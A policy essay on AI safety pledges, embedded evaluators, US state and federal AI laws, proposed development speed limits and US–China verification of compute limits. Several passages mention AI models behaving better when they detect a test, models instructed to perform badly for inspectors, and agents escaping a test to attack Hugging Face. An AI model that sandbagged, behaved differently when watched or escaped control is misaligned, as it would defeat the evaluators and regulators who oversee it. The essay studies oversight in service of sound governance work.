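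A company accused of breaking a safety pledge can face few consequences. Google released an experimental version of Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published a safety report on it only weeks later. Sixty British politicians signed a letter in August accusing the company of breaking its Seoul commitments, Time reported. Google replied that it was keeping them. Nobody had the authority to decide who was right, and the dispute had no visible effect on sales of the model.

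### How embedded evaluators work

An embedded evaluator is an outsider with an employee's access, so it can compare what a company has published with what its staff do, which is not possible with any scorecard.

If a company pledged to test every model for four weeks before release, outside researchers could see only a report saying it had done so. An embedded evaluator could look up when the tests began, check that the company released the same version it tested, and ask the testers in private whether a manager had told them to hurry. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says that evaluators will also be able to observe models during training and follow decisions about how the company builds and deploys them. This matters for incidents like the one at Hugging Face, which happened before there was a finished product to inspect.

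Earlier, METR lacked such access when it reviewed Anthropic's report on whether Claude Opus 4 might commit sabotage, so it had to assume that many of the company's answers were in good faith. METR warned that its methods would not hold up if a developer tried to game the review.

Even with full access, an evaluator can miss a project that nobody mentions, and a model may behave better when it detects a test. An evaluator also can't give orders, so if it finds that a company has cut its tests to two weeks, it can only report this. Whoever designs the arrangement therefore has to decide who receives the report, who pays for it and who can dismiss the evaluator.

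An evaluator's findings can go to the public, the company's board or the government. Publication lets rivals see whether the company is keeping its word, which is necessary for a pledge between competitors. Boards can act on details too sensitive to publish, and under the Accord the board committee receives the auditor's reports. A regulator could act even if the board did nothing, but none of the three pledges requires evaluators to report to a regulator.

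A company that hires its own evaluator creates a conflict of interest, because the evaluator may lose its next contract if its report is harsh. Arthur Andersen, which approved the accounts of the energy company Enron before its collapse in 2001, earned more from Enron for consulting and other work than for auditing. A common fund would reduce this conflict. For example, if the Accord's six signatories each paid $20 million a year into a fund, and the fund's managers assigned evaluators to companies for two years at a time, no evaluator would depend on the company it was judging.

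The power to dismiss evaluators matters just as much. Amodei cites the precedent of supervisors who sometimes work inside large banks, but they work for the government and the banks cannot dismiss them. A company that can end an evaluator's access at will can do so when a report would be most damaging. A pledge could allow dismissal only for misconduct, with published reasons and a replacement within 30 days.

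### What Anthropic and OpenAI have put in place

On 18 September 2026, six days after Amodei promised to admit embedded evaluators, Anthropic named its first: Faculty, an AI business owned by the consulting firm Accenture. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years. Accenture already runs the largest deployment of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, so it has other business with the company Faculty will evaluate. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic pays for the work directly but admits that pooled or government money would be better.

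Anthropic has gone furthest with METR. On 15 October it announced that six METR employees had company hardware, office space and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of its own risk assessment teams. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company wants outsiders to see its safety evidence and publish their conclusions because it can't publish all of that evidence itself without helping attackers or competitors.

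The terms divide evaluators into three levels, as CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes.

| Level | Access | Right to publish |
|---|---|---|
| First, including the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio | Enough for one narrow investigation | Only with Anthropic's approval |
| Second | More information | Without approval, but Anthropic can require redactions |
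| Third, METR | Similar to an employee's | Much the same as the second level |

Anthropic can't veto METR's findings, but it can remove material in narrow categories fixed in advance. METR may say publicly that it disagrees with a redaction, without revealing what Anthropic removed. These terms give the reviewer more freedom to publish than Anthropic and OpenAI first wanted. Reuters had reported earlier that week that the two companies were seeking significant control over what reviewers could publish.

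METR still cannot see customer data, legally privileged material or the models' architecture. Anthropic worries that architectural details could leak because evaluators may also work for its competitors, but it says it will generally try to share them when a safety question depends on them (Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*). The METR team works separately from METR researchers who have other projects with the company.

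The worry about leaks is reasonable, because every evaluator with access to secrets is another target for thieves. In August, METR disclosed two notable security incidents from that year, including the theft of a key that gave access to public models.

METR is also one of the four outside organizations whose assessments OpenAI announced in November, so it works with both rivals. That could help a pledge between them. If both promised to devote a fifth of their computing power to safety, one evaluator could apply the same definition of safety work to each. But the evaluator would also learn both companies' secrets, and neither would want its own shared with the other.

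SE Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR is not independent enough, has too few staff, and has no authority that Anthropic can't revoke. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. SE Gyges argues that an accountant with such ties would have to withdraw from an audit.

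Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs similarly said in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," since a team that size would spend most of its time reading. Large banks get whole teams of examiners. He still called the access a real step and suggested watching whether the number of evaluators grows as the models become more capable.

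Anthropic could end the arrangement, as critics say, but it would have to do so publicly, shortly after telling investors and customers that outside evaluation makes it accountable. That gives METR some protection, probably enough to publish mildly critical findings. Publishing would be harder if METR found that Anthropic should hold back an important model while a rival was about to release one.

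### Signs that a pledge is failing

A duty is too vague if nobody can describe an act that would break it. The Accord's promise of "robust internal controls" is nearly that vague, because almost any company could say its controls are robust. The January standards could fix this if they contain requirements that a company could fail, such as cutting off a model's internet access within ten minutes of an alarm. If they contain only aims and principles, the auditors will have little to check.

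Companies that don't sign matter most when they are strong enough to win the competition. Microsoft and Amazon signed the pledges of 2023 and 2024 but not the Accord, and no Chinese developer signed the Accord either. The first warning would be a signatory justifying a weaker standard by pointing to a company outside the pledge. Adding a dozen small companies would not remove that excuse.

A standard that matches what companies already do is harder to interpret. Anthropic and OpenAI had both announced outside evaluators before the White House set its December deadline, so they had to do little more to meet it. Such a standard could still stop companies from reducing their current precautions, but only if they can't lower it quietly. A pledge could require 90 days' notice before a company weakens a safeguard, along with a published comment from its evaluator.

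Trouble with the evaluators may be the earliest sign that a pledge no longer restrains a company. Their reports may come out only after the model's release, or the redactions may grow from a few lines to whole chapters. If a company replaces an evaluator soon after a critical report, its rivals should assume, until the new evaluator confirms otherwise, that the pledge no longer restrains it.

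## Shared safety floors set by law

A law binds even the companies that would refuse to sign a voluntary pledge. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, a voluntary guide from July 2025 to complying with the EU AI Act. Meta declined to sign the Code but still has to obey the Act.

A law also removes the antitrust problem, because developers that follow a legal order are not conspiring with one another.

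The drawback is that legislators act slowly and may regulate the wrong thing. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, supported only transparency laws until 2026, partly for this reason. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he argued that stricter rules might have created pointless paperwork and missed the real dangers while nobody knew what form the risks would take. By June 2026 he thought the risks were clear enough to regulate AI models like aircraft, with compulsory tests and government power to block unsafe models.

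### Four kinds of duty

A safety law can require developers to disclose what they do, have their models tested, meet a standard, or go more slowly. Suppose a developer could release a model four weeks earlier by cutting its safety tests from six weeks to two. Under a disclosure law, it can still do this if it discloses the cut. A law that requires six weeks of tests prevents the early release, but the developer can still release the model after the tests even if the results are bad.

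If a model has to meet a standard before release, developers gain little by rushing, because a model that fails has to be fixed first. A speed limit goes further, since even a developer that passes every test early has to wait. Only these two measures remove much of the gain from rushing, but disclosure and testing still matter because a regulator can't enforce a standard without knowing what developers are doing.

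### What the enacted laws require

The EU AI Act has applied to general-purpose models since 2 August 2025. Its stricter rules cover models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training used more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Developers must evaluate these models, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the weights from theft. Under the Code of Practice, developers also state in advance how much risk they will accept, and they may not go ahead with a model that exceeds that level. This requirement is the closest any of these laws comes to a standard, but each developer proposes its own level of acceptable risk.

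California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. It covers developers that use more than 10²⁶ operations to train a model, ten times the EU's figure, but its main duties apply only to those with annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish a safety framework, follow it, and report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. If they make an important change to the framework, they must publish the new version and their reasons within 30 days. This rule would have made it harder for Anthropic to quietly drop its promise about AI Safety Level 4.

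California sets no minimum for what the framework must promise, which gives developers a reason to write vague ones. A company that promises four weeks of testing breaks the law if it tests for three, while a company that promises only "appropriate testing" probably doesn't break it by testing for one.

New York's RAISE Act imposes similar duties from January 2027. According to Tam's *United States*, a lawyer's summary of the new rules, Illinois' SB 315 adds annual independent compliance audits from 2028, and Connecticut has a narrower law on internal risk reporting and whistleblowers. An auditor can find that a company skipped tests it had promised, but can't fail the company because it promised too few tests.

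| Law | Disclose | Be tested | Meet a standard | Go slower |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, since August 2025 | Yes | Yes, at least by the developer | Partly; the developer must reduce serious risks but proposes what is acceptable | No |
| California's SB 53, since January 2026 | Yes | The developer describes its own tests | Only the developer's own framework | No |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Yes | The developer describes its own tests | Only the developer's own framework | No |
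| Illinois' SB 315, audits from 2028 | Yes | Auditors check compliance every year | No common safety standard | No |

### Enforcement and the size of the fines

Enforcement had hardly begun by early December 2026. New York's law was not yet in force, Illinois' first audits were more than a year away, and the European Commission had only had the power to fine developers of general-purpose models since August.

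An early dispute in California showed how hard it can be to enforce a safety framework that a company wrote for itself. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 by releasing a coding model without safeguards that OpenAI's framework required. OpenAI said it had complied, and the two disagreed about what the framework meant. California's investigation of the attack on Hugging Face concerns much more serious conduct and may be a better test of the state's powers.

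The American fines are small. For a developer with $50 billion in annual revenue, the largest penalties compare as follows.

| Law | Largest fine | Equivalent for this developer |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | $1 million per violation | About 10 minutes of revenue |
| New York's RAISE Act | $3 million for a repeated violation | About half an hour of revenue |
| EU AI Act | 3 percent of worldwide annual revenue, or €15 million if that is more | $1.5 billion, or 11 days of revenue |

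Suppose this developer could earn an extra $500 million by releasing a model a month early without the required safety work. The European fine would deter it if the chance of paying the maximum were above one in three. California's fine would not deter it even if payment were certain, unless a court counted hundreds of separate violations. The state laws therefore have to rely mostly on publicity and on the evidence they produce for other lawsuits.

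### Amodei's five principles

None of the enacted laws limits how fast a developer may go. Amodei proposed such a limit on 30 November 2026, as part of an outline for federal legislation. UA.News summarizes his five principles:

1. Developers assess a model's risks before training it, before using it internally and before selling it, and they publicly report serious incidents.
2. A government agency or licensed private organizations test the models, and a regulator can block a dangerous one.
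3. Embedded evaluators check whether each company follows the rules.
4. A speed limit prevents full recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds its successors without people.
5. The law also slows the frontier as a whole, by limiting the computing power that developers spend on capability or by making further progress depend on safety measures.

The speed limit would start as a wait of about 60 to 90 days before a developer could use a much stronger new model to help build later ones. The regulator could extend the wait considerably, and there would be narrow exemptions for safety work. If a developer trained such a model every 120 days, a 90-day wait would keep the newest one out of capability research three-quarters of the time. If it trained one every 60 days, its capability researchers would always be at least one model behind. Anthropic may fall behind its rivals by keeping its voluntary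 14-day rule, but no developer would fall behind by obeying the speed limit, because its rivals would have to wait too.

Whether the wait works depends on who decides that a model is "much stronger". If developers decide, they can split one large advance into five small ones, none of which triggers the wait. A regulator could prevent this by comparing each model with the last one that completed a wait instead of with the model just before it.

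A company could also use the exemption for safety work to get around the law while technically complying. A safety team could have the new model write better software for running experiments, and the capability team could start using that software the next day. To prevent this, the law would have to cover what the model produces as well as access to the model. An embedded evaluator could check compliance by tracing a sample of the capability team's code and training data back to the model that produced it.

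For the fifth principle, Amodei prefers safety conditions to a limit on computing power. Chips and electricity are easier to measure than safety, but a fixed amount of computing power yields more capability each year as methods improve. Under his version, a regulator would set capability thresholds, and a developer that reached one could not train or deploy further models until it had suitable safeguards. This would be a full safety standard if the regulator also decided which safeguards were suitable.

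### Altman and Brockman's capability limits

On the same day, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed limits on how far superintelligence may exceed human intelligence. They argue that people might be unable to control even a perfectly aligned system if it were far beyond their understanding. Developers would have to show they had sufficient safeguards before passing each capability threshold, and the limits could rise as safety methods and people's own abilities improved. Passing the first threshold would depend on monitorability, meaning how well people can follow what a model is doing.

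The idea built on a 22 November essay by Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist. He asked developers to agree on shared measures of progress and on how much monitoring must improve before each threshold (Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026)). OpenAI's preferred measure is perplexity, where lower is better. A model with a perplexity of 8 is, on average, as unsure of the next piece of text as if it were choosing among 8 equally likely options.

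Companies' perplexity figures are hard to compare partly because perplexity depends on how a model divides up the text. Suppose two models each give a passage a probability of 2⁻³⁰⁰⁰. If one divides the passage into 1,000 pieces and the other into 1,500, their perplexities are 2³, or 8, and 2², or 4. The second model looks much better, although both predict the passage equally well. Regulators could correct for this by measuring every model's uncertainty per character on the same secret text.

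The incentive a limit creates would be harder to correct for. Companies usually want their models to do well on tests, but a developer close to a limit would want its model to look weak. The developer could submit an early version, or stop improving the model's text prediction and make it more capable by other means, such as reinforcement learning. A regulator would therefore need to test the version that the company's own staff use.

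OpenAI concedes that applying the standards will "inevitably require some degree of judgment", but it doesn't name a verifier or a penalty, or explain what role the government would have. In a post quoted in NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), Altman called the proposal "a high-level idea" whose details will matter a lot.

OpenAI presents the proposal as an industry standard, but it probably needs a law because antitrust law makes a private agreement of this kind risky.

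### The bills in Congress

By early December 2026 members of Congress had proposed several bills that would go beyond disclosure, but none had become law. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three that would each create a new regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models. Two others would give powers to the Department of Homeland Security or to a new department.

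| Bill | Status in early December | Who would test or check | Limit on speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act (Beyer, Jacobs and Maloy) | Discussion draft | Government evaluators inside the companies | The regulator could limit growth in capabilities or in the resources used to develop them |
| MONITOR Act (Schiff) | Newly introduced | Independent organizations, with government approval before release | None directly |
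| FRONTIER Act (Trahan's revision) | Revision of a bill from July | Independent organizations | None, but disclosure and audits of AI that helps build AI |
| AI Kill Switch Act (Lieu and Moran) | In a House committee | Companies report incidents to Homeland Security | The department could order a slowdown or shutdown |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (Sanders and Casar) | In committee in both chambers | A new Department of Artificial Intelligence | A pause until safety rules exist, and a ban on superintelligence |

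Hashim and colleagues judge the SAFE AI Act to be the strongest of the first three. Models would have to meet government standards, and the regulator could require enough human oversight to rule out fully automated AI research. Developers would also be liable when their models harmed third parties through unintended actions, which would help outsiders whom customers' choices don't protect. But most of the bill would take effect only 18 months after passage. If Congress passed it in March 2027, the limits on growth could not begin before September 2028, although the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately.

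Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) offer some theoretical support for limiting growth. They model a regulator that learns about a technology both by letting it expand and by waiting. They find that a cap on how fast the technology may expand, adjusted as the regulator learns, gives the best guarantee against the worst case. It is also the only rule with this guarantee that the regulator would not later want to abandon. The result assumes that the regulator can measure the technology's scale, which is hard to do with AI. For example, a cap on the computing power used for training would miss gains from letting a finished model reason for longer.

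The AI Kill Switch Act has larger penalties than the state laws: up to $2 million a day, or $20 million a day for defying an emergency order. For a developer with $50 billion in annual revenue, $20 million is about 15 percent of daily revenue. The bill covers systems that cost more than $100 million in computing power to train and earned their operator at least $500 million in the previous year.

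The bill's exemptions are too wide, however. It covers only systems offered to others and excludes incidents during structured testing. Lieu and Moran introduced it two days after OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the attack began in a test and involved an unreleased model. The bill might therefore not have applied to the event that prompted it. A developer could also label risky internal work as testing to exempt it.

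The Sanders–Casar bill has the widest reach. Nobody could train or modify a system above 10²⁵ operations until the new department was fully staffed and had made its safety rules, and some reckless violations could carry up to 20 years in prison (The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*). Casar argues that slowing down is not enough for AI "too powerful for humans to control". Amodei thinks a halt is neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states might build such systems first. Because the pause would last until the department was fully staffed, a president could prolong it by leaving posts empty.

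Any of these bills would need Republican votes. After November's elections, Democrats will hold 56 of the 100 seats in the Senate, where most bills need 60 votes to advance and 67 to override a veto. The MONITOR Act would require licensing before release, which one of Trump's executive orders rules out. The law firm Crowell & Moring, in *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), expects bipartisan interest to create openings but considers the scope and timing of any law uncertain.

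### Anthropic's leaked draft

Six weeks before Amodei published his principles, Politico obtained a weaker bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Under that draft, the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk had to come from a cyberattack, a biological weapon or a model evading its developer's control. The Commerce Department would have to ask a federal judge to suspend the model, according to Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI*.

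The damage figures in Anthropic's draft resemble those in California's law, but California uses them to define the catastrophic risks that companies must assess and report, while the draft used them to limit when the government could intervene. The draft also left out automated AI research, which Amodei had listed in June as one of four areas that needed compulsory testing. A model that speeds up the building of its successors may be dangerous without posing any imminent harm, so the draft did little to address the race among AI developers.

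Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, argues that the bill might have made a dangerous model harder to stop than it already was. Charlie Bullock, quoted in Mowshowitz's *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, thought the bill reasonable but weaker than the FRONTIER Act on rulemaking and emergency shutdowns. He suggested it may be weaker there because a president who disliked a particular AI company could most easily abuse those powers. Requiring a judge's approval is a sensible protection against such abuse, and a law could avoid delay by letting the regulator stop a model at once and requiring a court to review the order within a few days.

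Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's work with the federal government, replied that the draft did not contain everything the company wanted and that some of the ideas on pacing were too new to put into legal language. He promised to revise the part that would override state laws (Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*). Amodei's November principles are much stronger than the draft. The text Anthropic's lobbyists support once Congress starts to negotiate will be better evidence of the company's position.

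### Costs for newcomers and open-weight developers

The most common objection to these laws is that they protect the companies already in the lead. In 2025, David Sacks accused Anthropic of seeking regulatory capture, in which an industry shapes the rules for its own benefit. According to UA.News, the economist Alex Tabarrok replies that real capture tends to happen slowly and out of public view, whereas the public is following the AI debate closely and is wary of the industry.

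Compliance costs small companies proportionally more. If audits and reports cost $10 million a year, that is 2 percent of revenue for a company that earns $500 million but only 0.02 percent for one that earns $50 billion. The revenue thresholds protect startups, but not a challenger that has just passed them. Legislators could reduce the problem by charging for audits in proportion to revenue and phasing in the duties over a few years. They should not exempt challengers from safety standards altogether, since companies that are behind may be the most tempted to take risks.

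The objection that safety rules lead to regulatory capture is stronger for some rules than others. Reporting requirements favour the leaders, because a company with hundreds of safety staff can easily produce another report. A limit on the speed of development restrains whoever is in front and can help those behind catch up. But a limit on each company's rate of growth would stop challengers from growing faster than the leaders, which could protect the leaders' position. Setting the same ceiling for every company would avoid this problem.

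Developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download, can publish a safety framework and test a model before release, but they can't shut down copies on other people's computers or add new safeguards to them. A rule requiring a working off switch could therefore amount to a ban on open release. Supporters of such a rule can answer that an irreversible mistake calls for more care beforehand. A law could take account of both points by requiring stricter tests before an open release but not control afterwards.

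### Moving the work abroad

Critics also warn that strict rules would weaken the country that adopts them, because its developers would move abroad or fall behind foreign rivals. Developers can't easily escape rules about products by moving. The EU AI Act applies to any developer that puts a model on the European market, wherever it trained the model, so a company that moved its laboratory would still have to comply or give up its European customers.

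Rules about internal research are easier to escape. A developer could run its automated research in a country without a waiting period and import only the finished model. To prevent this, the law could bar the sale of any model whose developer had not observed the waiting period, but regulators would then need records from the foreign laboratory.

According to Mowshowitz's summary, Amodei responds to the threat from China by arguing that the United States has other ways to slow China down and enough of a lead to take reasonable precautions. He supports three bills to tighten controls on chip exports. This argument is stronger for a single delay than for a permanent speed limit, because a wait that applies to every new model uses up more of the lead each time.

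### Federal law and stricter state law

A federal law could also lower the floor if it replaced stricter state laws, which lawyers call preemption. The technology industry wants one set of rules for the whole country. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, its trade group, counted 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, 131 of which became law. It estimated that preemption would be worth about $600 billion to the federal government through 2035, mostly in extra tax revenue from faster adoption of AI. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) notes that the estimate rests on the group's own assumptions. The group's president, Matt Schruers, also argues that conflicting state rules burden small businesses most (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*).

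That argument is stronger for everyday uses of AI than for frontier safety, where the laws of California and New York are similar and cover only a few large companies. States can also act sooner than Congress. Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator in Utah, opposed a proposal in Congress to suspend state laws for three years, calling three years "a lifetime in AI".

The Trump administration has tried to limit state AI laws without an act of Congress. In July 2025 the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on such laws from a budget bill. That December, Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. In February 2026 the White House called Fiefia's frontier AI bill "unfixable", and the bill did not pass Utah's Senate (Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026)).

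The FRONTIER Act, as proposed in Congress in July 2026, would have stopped states from adding new duties on risk disclosure, audits and incident reports. On 19 November Trahan announced a revision that would override only weaker state laws. Amodei now also wants federal law to be mainly a floor, with states free to go further in most areas, and he says that obeying it should not protect companies from lawsuits over the harm they cause.

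Courts would still have to decide which state laws are stricter. If federal law required a test before each release and a state required a yearly audit of the whole company, it would be hard to tell which law protected people more. Congress could avoid the question by letting every state safety rule stand unless a developer could not obey both that rule and federal law.

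## Coordination between states

A national law restrains foreign developers only if they want access to that country's market. In the hypothetical race, a fast developer outside the agreement made it much more tempting for signatories to break it, and a developer backed by a foreign government could be that outsider. Governments could close this gap by agreeing on limits. By early December 2026, governments had agreed to hold talks, share research and set up a way to warn each other about accidents, but the United States and China had not agreed to limit how capable their AI systems become.

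### Choosing the limit, the members and the penalty

Governments that want such an agreement have to decide what to limit. Training compute, the number of computing operations used to train a model, is the easiest to measure, but the limit would need regular tightening as methods improve. A limit on capability would address the danger more directly, but inspectors would have to test models that a state might hide or instruct to perform badly.

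A limit on deployment would still let a state use a dangerous model in secret, including to build the next one. A limit on military use is the easiest for leaders to accept because it doesn't slow development, which means it does little to slow the race. It is also very hard to check, because a drone that needs a person's permission to fire may differ by only a few lines of software from one that doesn't.

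The United States and China both have to join any serious limit on development, since they are home to nearly all the leading developers. Taiwan, the Netherlands and South Korea matter too because their companies make most of the advanced chips, the machines that print them and the memory they need. If those countries joined, they could refuse to supply a state that stayed outside. Countries such as Malaysia that host large data centres for foreign companies would also have to join or accept inspections.

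No court can reliably fine a great power, so the usual penalty for a breach is that the other members stop complying too. In the invented race, this threat deters cheating once the chance of timely detection exceeds about 15 percent, assuming undetected cheating is worth 48 to the cheat. If a government valued it at 100 because it expected the winner to dominate the world militarily, the chance of detection would have to exceed about 66 percent. Such a state therefore needs much better verification than companies competing for customers.

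Members also need smaller penalties for smaller breaches. If the only penalty is ending the agreement, governments will ignore a late report, and then perhaps the next one. They could instead start with an extra inspection, then cut off chip supplies, and resume development only after a serious breach, such as a secret data centre.

### What governments have agreed so far

The first AI safety summit took place in November 2023 at Bletchley Park in England. The United States and China both signed its declaration, which recognized that the most advanced models could cause catastrophic harm. Later meetings produced more signatures but no limit on development.

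| Date | Step | Who joined | What it obliged them to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | Bletchley Declaration | 28 countries and the EU, including the US and China | Nothing binding; they agreed to cooperate on research and meet again |
| May 2024 | Seoul ministerial statement | 27 countries and the EU, without China | Nothing binding; they intended to work on thresholds for severe risk |
| November 2024 | Network of AI safety institutes | Nine countries and the EU, without China | Nothing binding; they agreed to share research and test models together |
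| November 2024 | Statement on nuclear weapons | The US and China | Nothing binding; both affirmed human control over the decision to use them |
| February 2025 | Paris statement | About 60 signatories, including China but not the US or Britain | Nothing binding; they supported open, inclusive and sustainable AI |
| February 2026 | Delhi declaration | More than 80 signatories, including the US and China | Nothing binding; they supported wider access to AI and its benefits |
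| September 2026 | Dialogue and incident channel | The US and China | To talk again by November and set up a channel for warnings |

The summits moved away from safety as they grew. In Paris, US Vice President JD Vance said that the future of AI would not be won "by hand-wringing about safety". The United States joined the declaration at the Delhi summit a year later, where the main subject was access to AI and its economic benefits.

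Supporters can fairly say that the summits were never meant to produce a treaty. The summits led governments to commission the *International AI Safety Report*, and at Seoul companies promised to publish safety frameworks. The network of safety institutes may prove more useful for a future limit on capability, which states can enforce only if their testers get the same result from the same model. Its members have practised this by testing models together in several languages and comparing the results. But China is not a member, so it has no common test with the United States, and the agreement of these two countries matters most. In December 2025 the members dropped the word "safety" from the network's name, which now refers to measurement, evaluation and science.

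### What the United States and China have agreed

On 16 November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that people must keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The statement included no provision for inspections, and it required little concession from either government because neither was likely to want a machine to start a nuclear war. It did show that the two rivals could agree to rule out one use of AI.

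Talks resumed under President Trump as part of trade negotiations. On 24 September, China's commerce ministry said that the two sides had held their first AI dialogue during the latest trade round (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). Xi was visiting Washington that week, and the two governments then announced a regular dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) notes that the summit itself ended without a formal AI agreement.

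The published texts differ slightly. The American one places the next exchange "by November 2026" and the Chinese one "in November", according to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) from ChinaTechNews.com. On 10 November Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, said he also expected the two sides to compare how they test advanced models before release (*US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, The Straits Times, 2026).

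In early December it was still unclear whether the dialogue had taken place on time. *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a report from Taiwan's United Daily News (聯合新聞網), gave the 27th as the date both sides had confirmed. Trump and Xi had met in Shenzhen on 19 November, where Xi called for the two countries to guard against AI's risks and keep it under human control (Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026)). That meeting was loosely an exchange about AI, but an hour was too short for the two presidents to work out the details of an alert system.

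Ten days before the planned session, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) pointed out that neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert. Those details matter because the channel is the only practical safety measure the two countries have agreed on.

If a Chinese company's AI agents escaped from a test and broke into an American hospital network, American officials might take it for a deliberate attack. If a Chinese official called within an hour to explain what happened and how to block the agents, the two governments would be less likely to retaliate against each other. For this to work, they have to agree on which incidents require a call, keep somebody on duty at all hours, and promise not to treat a warning as an admission of guilt. They also have to answer the calls, and setting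 up a line doesn't guarantee that they will. In February 2023, China declined a call from the US defense secretary after American forces shot down a Chinese balloon.

The November summit also produced a broader understanding about military AI. Bessent told CNBC the next day that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). This understanding covers far more than nuclear weapons but is less formal. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks included it, and TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* says that neither government explained how anyone would monitor it.

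Bessent's account leaves the scope unclear. He spoke of "any military decisions" but also of AI not acting alone in "major military actions". A drone that chooses its own target in a small battle would violate the first version but perhaps not the second. The two governments would have to settle this in writing before either could accuse the other of a breach.

### How inspectors could check a limit

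Very large training runs are hard to hide. Nvidia's H100, a common AI chip, performs about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second in training. A run of 10²⁶ operations, the threshold in California's law, would occupy 100,000 of these chips for about 29 days, or 1,000 of them for almost eight years. The 100,000 chips would draw roughly 140 megawatts, more than 100,000 American homes use, and satellite images can show the cooling equipment and power lines of a site that size.

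A lower limit is much harder to check. Those 1,000 chips could complete a run of 10²⁴ operations in 29 days, using about as much power as a large office building. Looking for giant buildings isn't enough to enforce a limit that low, so inspectors also have to know where the chips are.

Each state would first declare its data centres and the chips in them, and inspectors would compare the declaration with satellite images, electricity records and the chip makers' sales. If a country had bought 5 million chips and its declared sites held 4.8 million, the missing 200,000 might be broken or in storage. But if they were in use, they could complete a training run of 10²⁶ operations in about two weeks, so inspectors could not ignore even this 4 percent gap.

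Chips could also report roughly where they are. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if a trusted server in Singapore receives a chip's reply within 4 milliseconds of sending a request, the chip must be within 400 kilometres and can't be in Shanghai. Reuters reported in December 2025 that Nvidia had built location software that customers could choose to install. A smuggler would not install it, however, and a chip that stops replying might be hidden or switched off.

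Inspectors could then visit the declared sites, count the chips and seal the equipment. Because a state could finish a month-long run between two quarterly inspections, inspectors would also need monitoring that continued while they were away, such as cameras or tamper-evident seals.

The hardest thing to check is what the chips are computing. *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposes that chips occasionally save a snapshot of the model they are training and that the developer keep a full record of the run. Inspectors would rerun parts of the record and check that the results match the snapshots. Suppose the record has 1,000 segments and the developer has faked 50. If inspectors rerun 60 segments at random, they have about a 95 percent chance of picking at least one fake, using 6 percent of the computation of the original run.

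No state has tried to verify a rival's AI training by inspecting its data centres. Inspectors would have to work with a copy of the developer's most valuable secrets, and the developer would have to trust the inspectors' equipment. Inspectors would also have to distinguish training from ordinary use, which has become harder because a model in reinforcement learning spends much of its time producing answers, as it does for customers. They could check declared chips by rerunning the recorded computations, but this would give them no information about undeclared chips.

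| Method | What it can show | How ready it is |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite images and power records | Where the largest data centres are | Usable now |
| Declarations and chip sales records | Whether many chips are missing | Usable now, but smuggling and old sales leave gaps |
| Location checks | The rough position of a cooperating chip | Early products exist; states have not used them in a treaty |
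| Visits, seals and cameras | How many chips a declared site holds | Familiar from arms control, untested for AI |
| Reruns of training records | Whether declared chips did what the developer reported | Research |
| Chips that refuse a forbidden run | Would enforce a limit directly | Research |

Spies and whistleblowers would detect some of the violations that other monitoring misses. A secret project at the frontier needs hundreds of skilled people, and one of them may talk. A treaty can encourage this by protecting people who report violations, though this helps little in a country that would imprison them anyway.

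### What two arms treaties suggest

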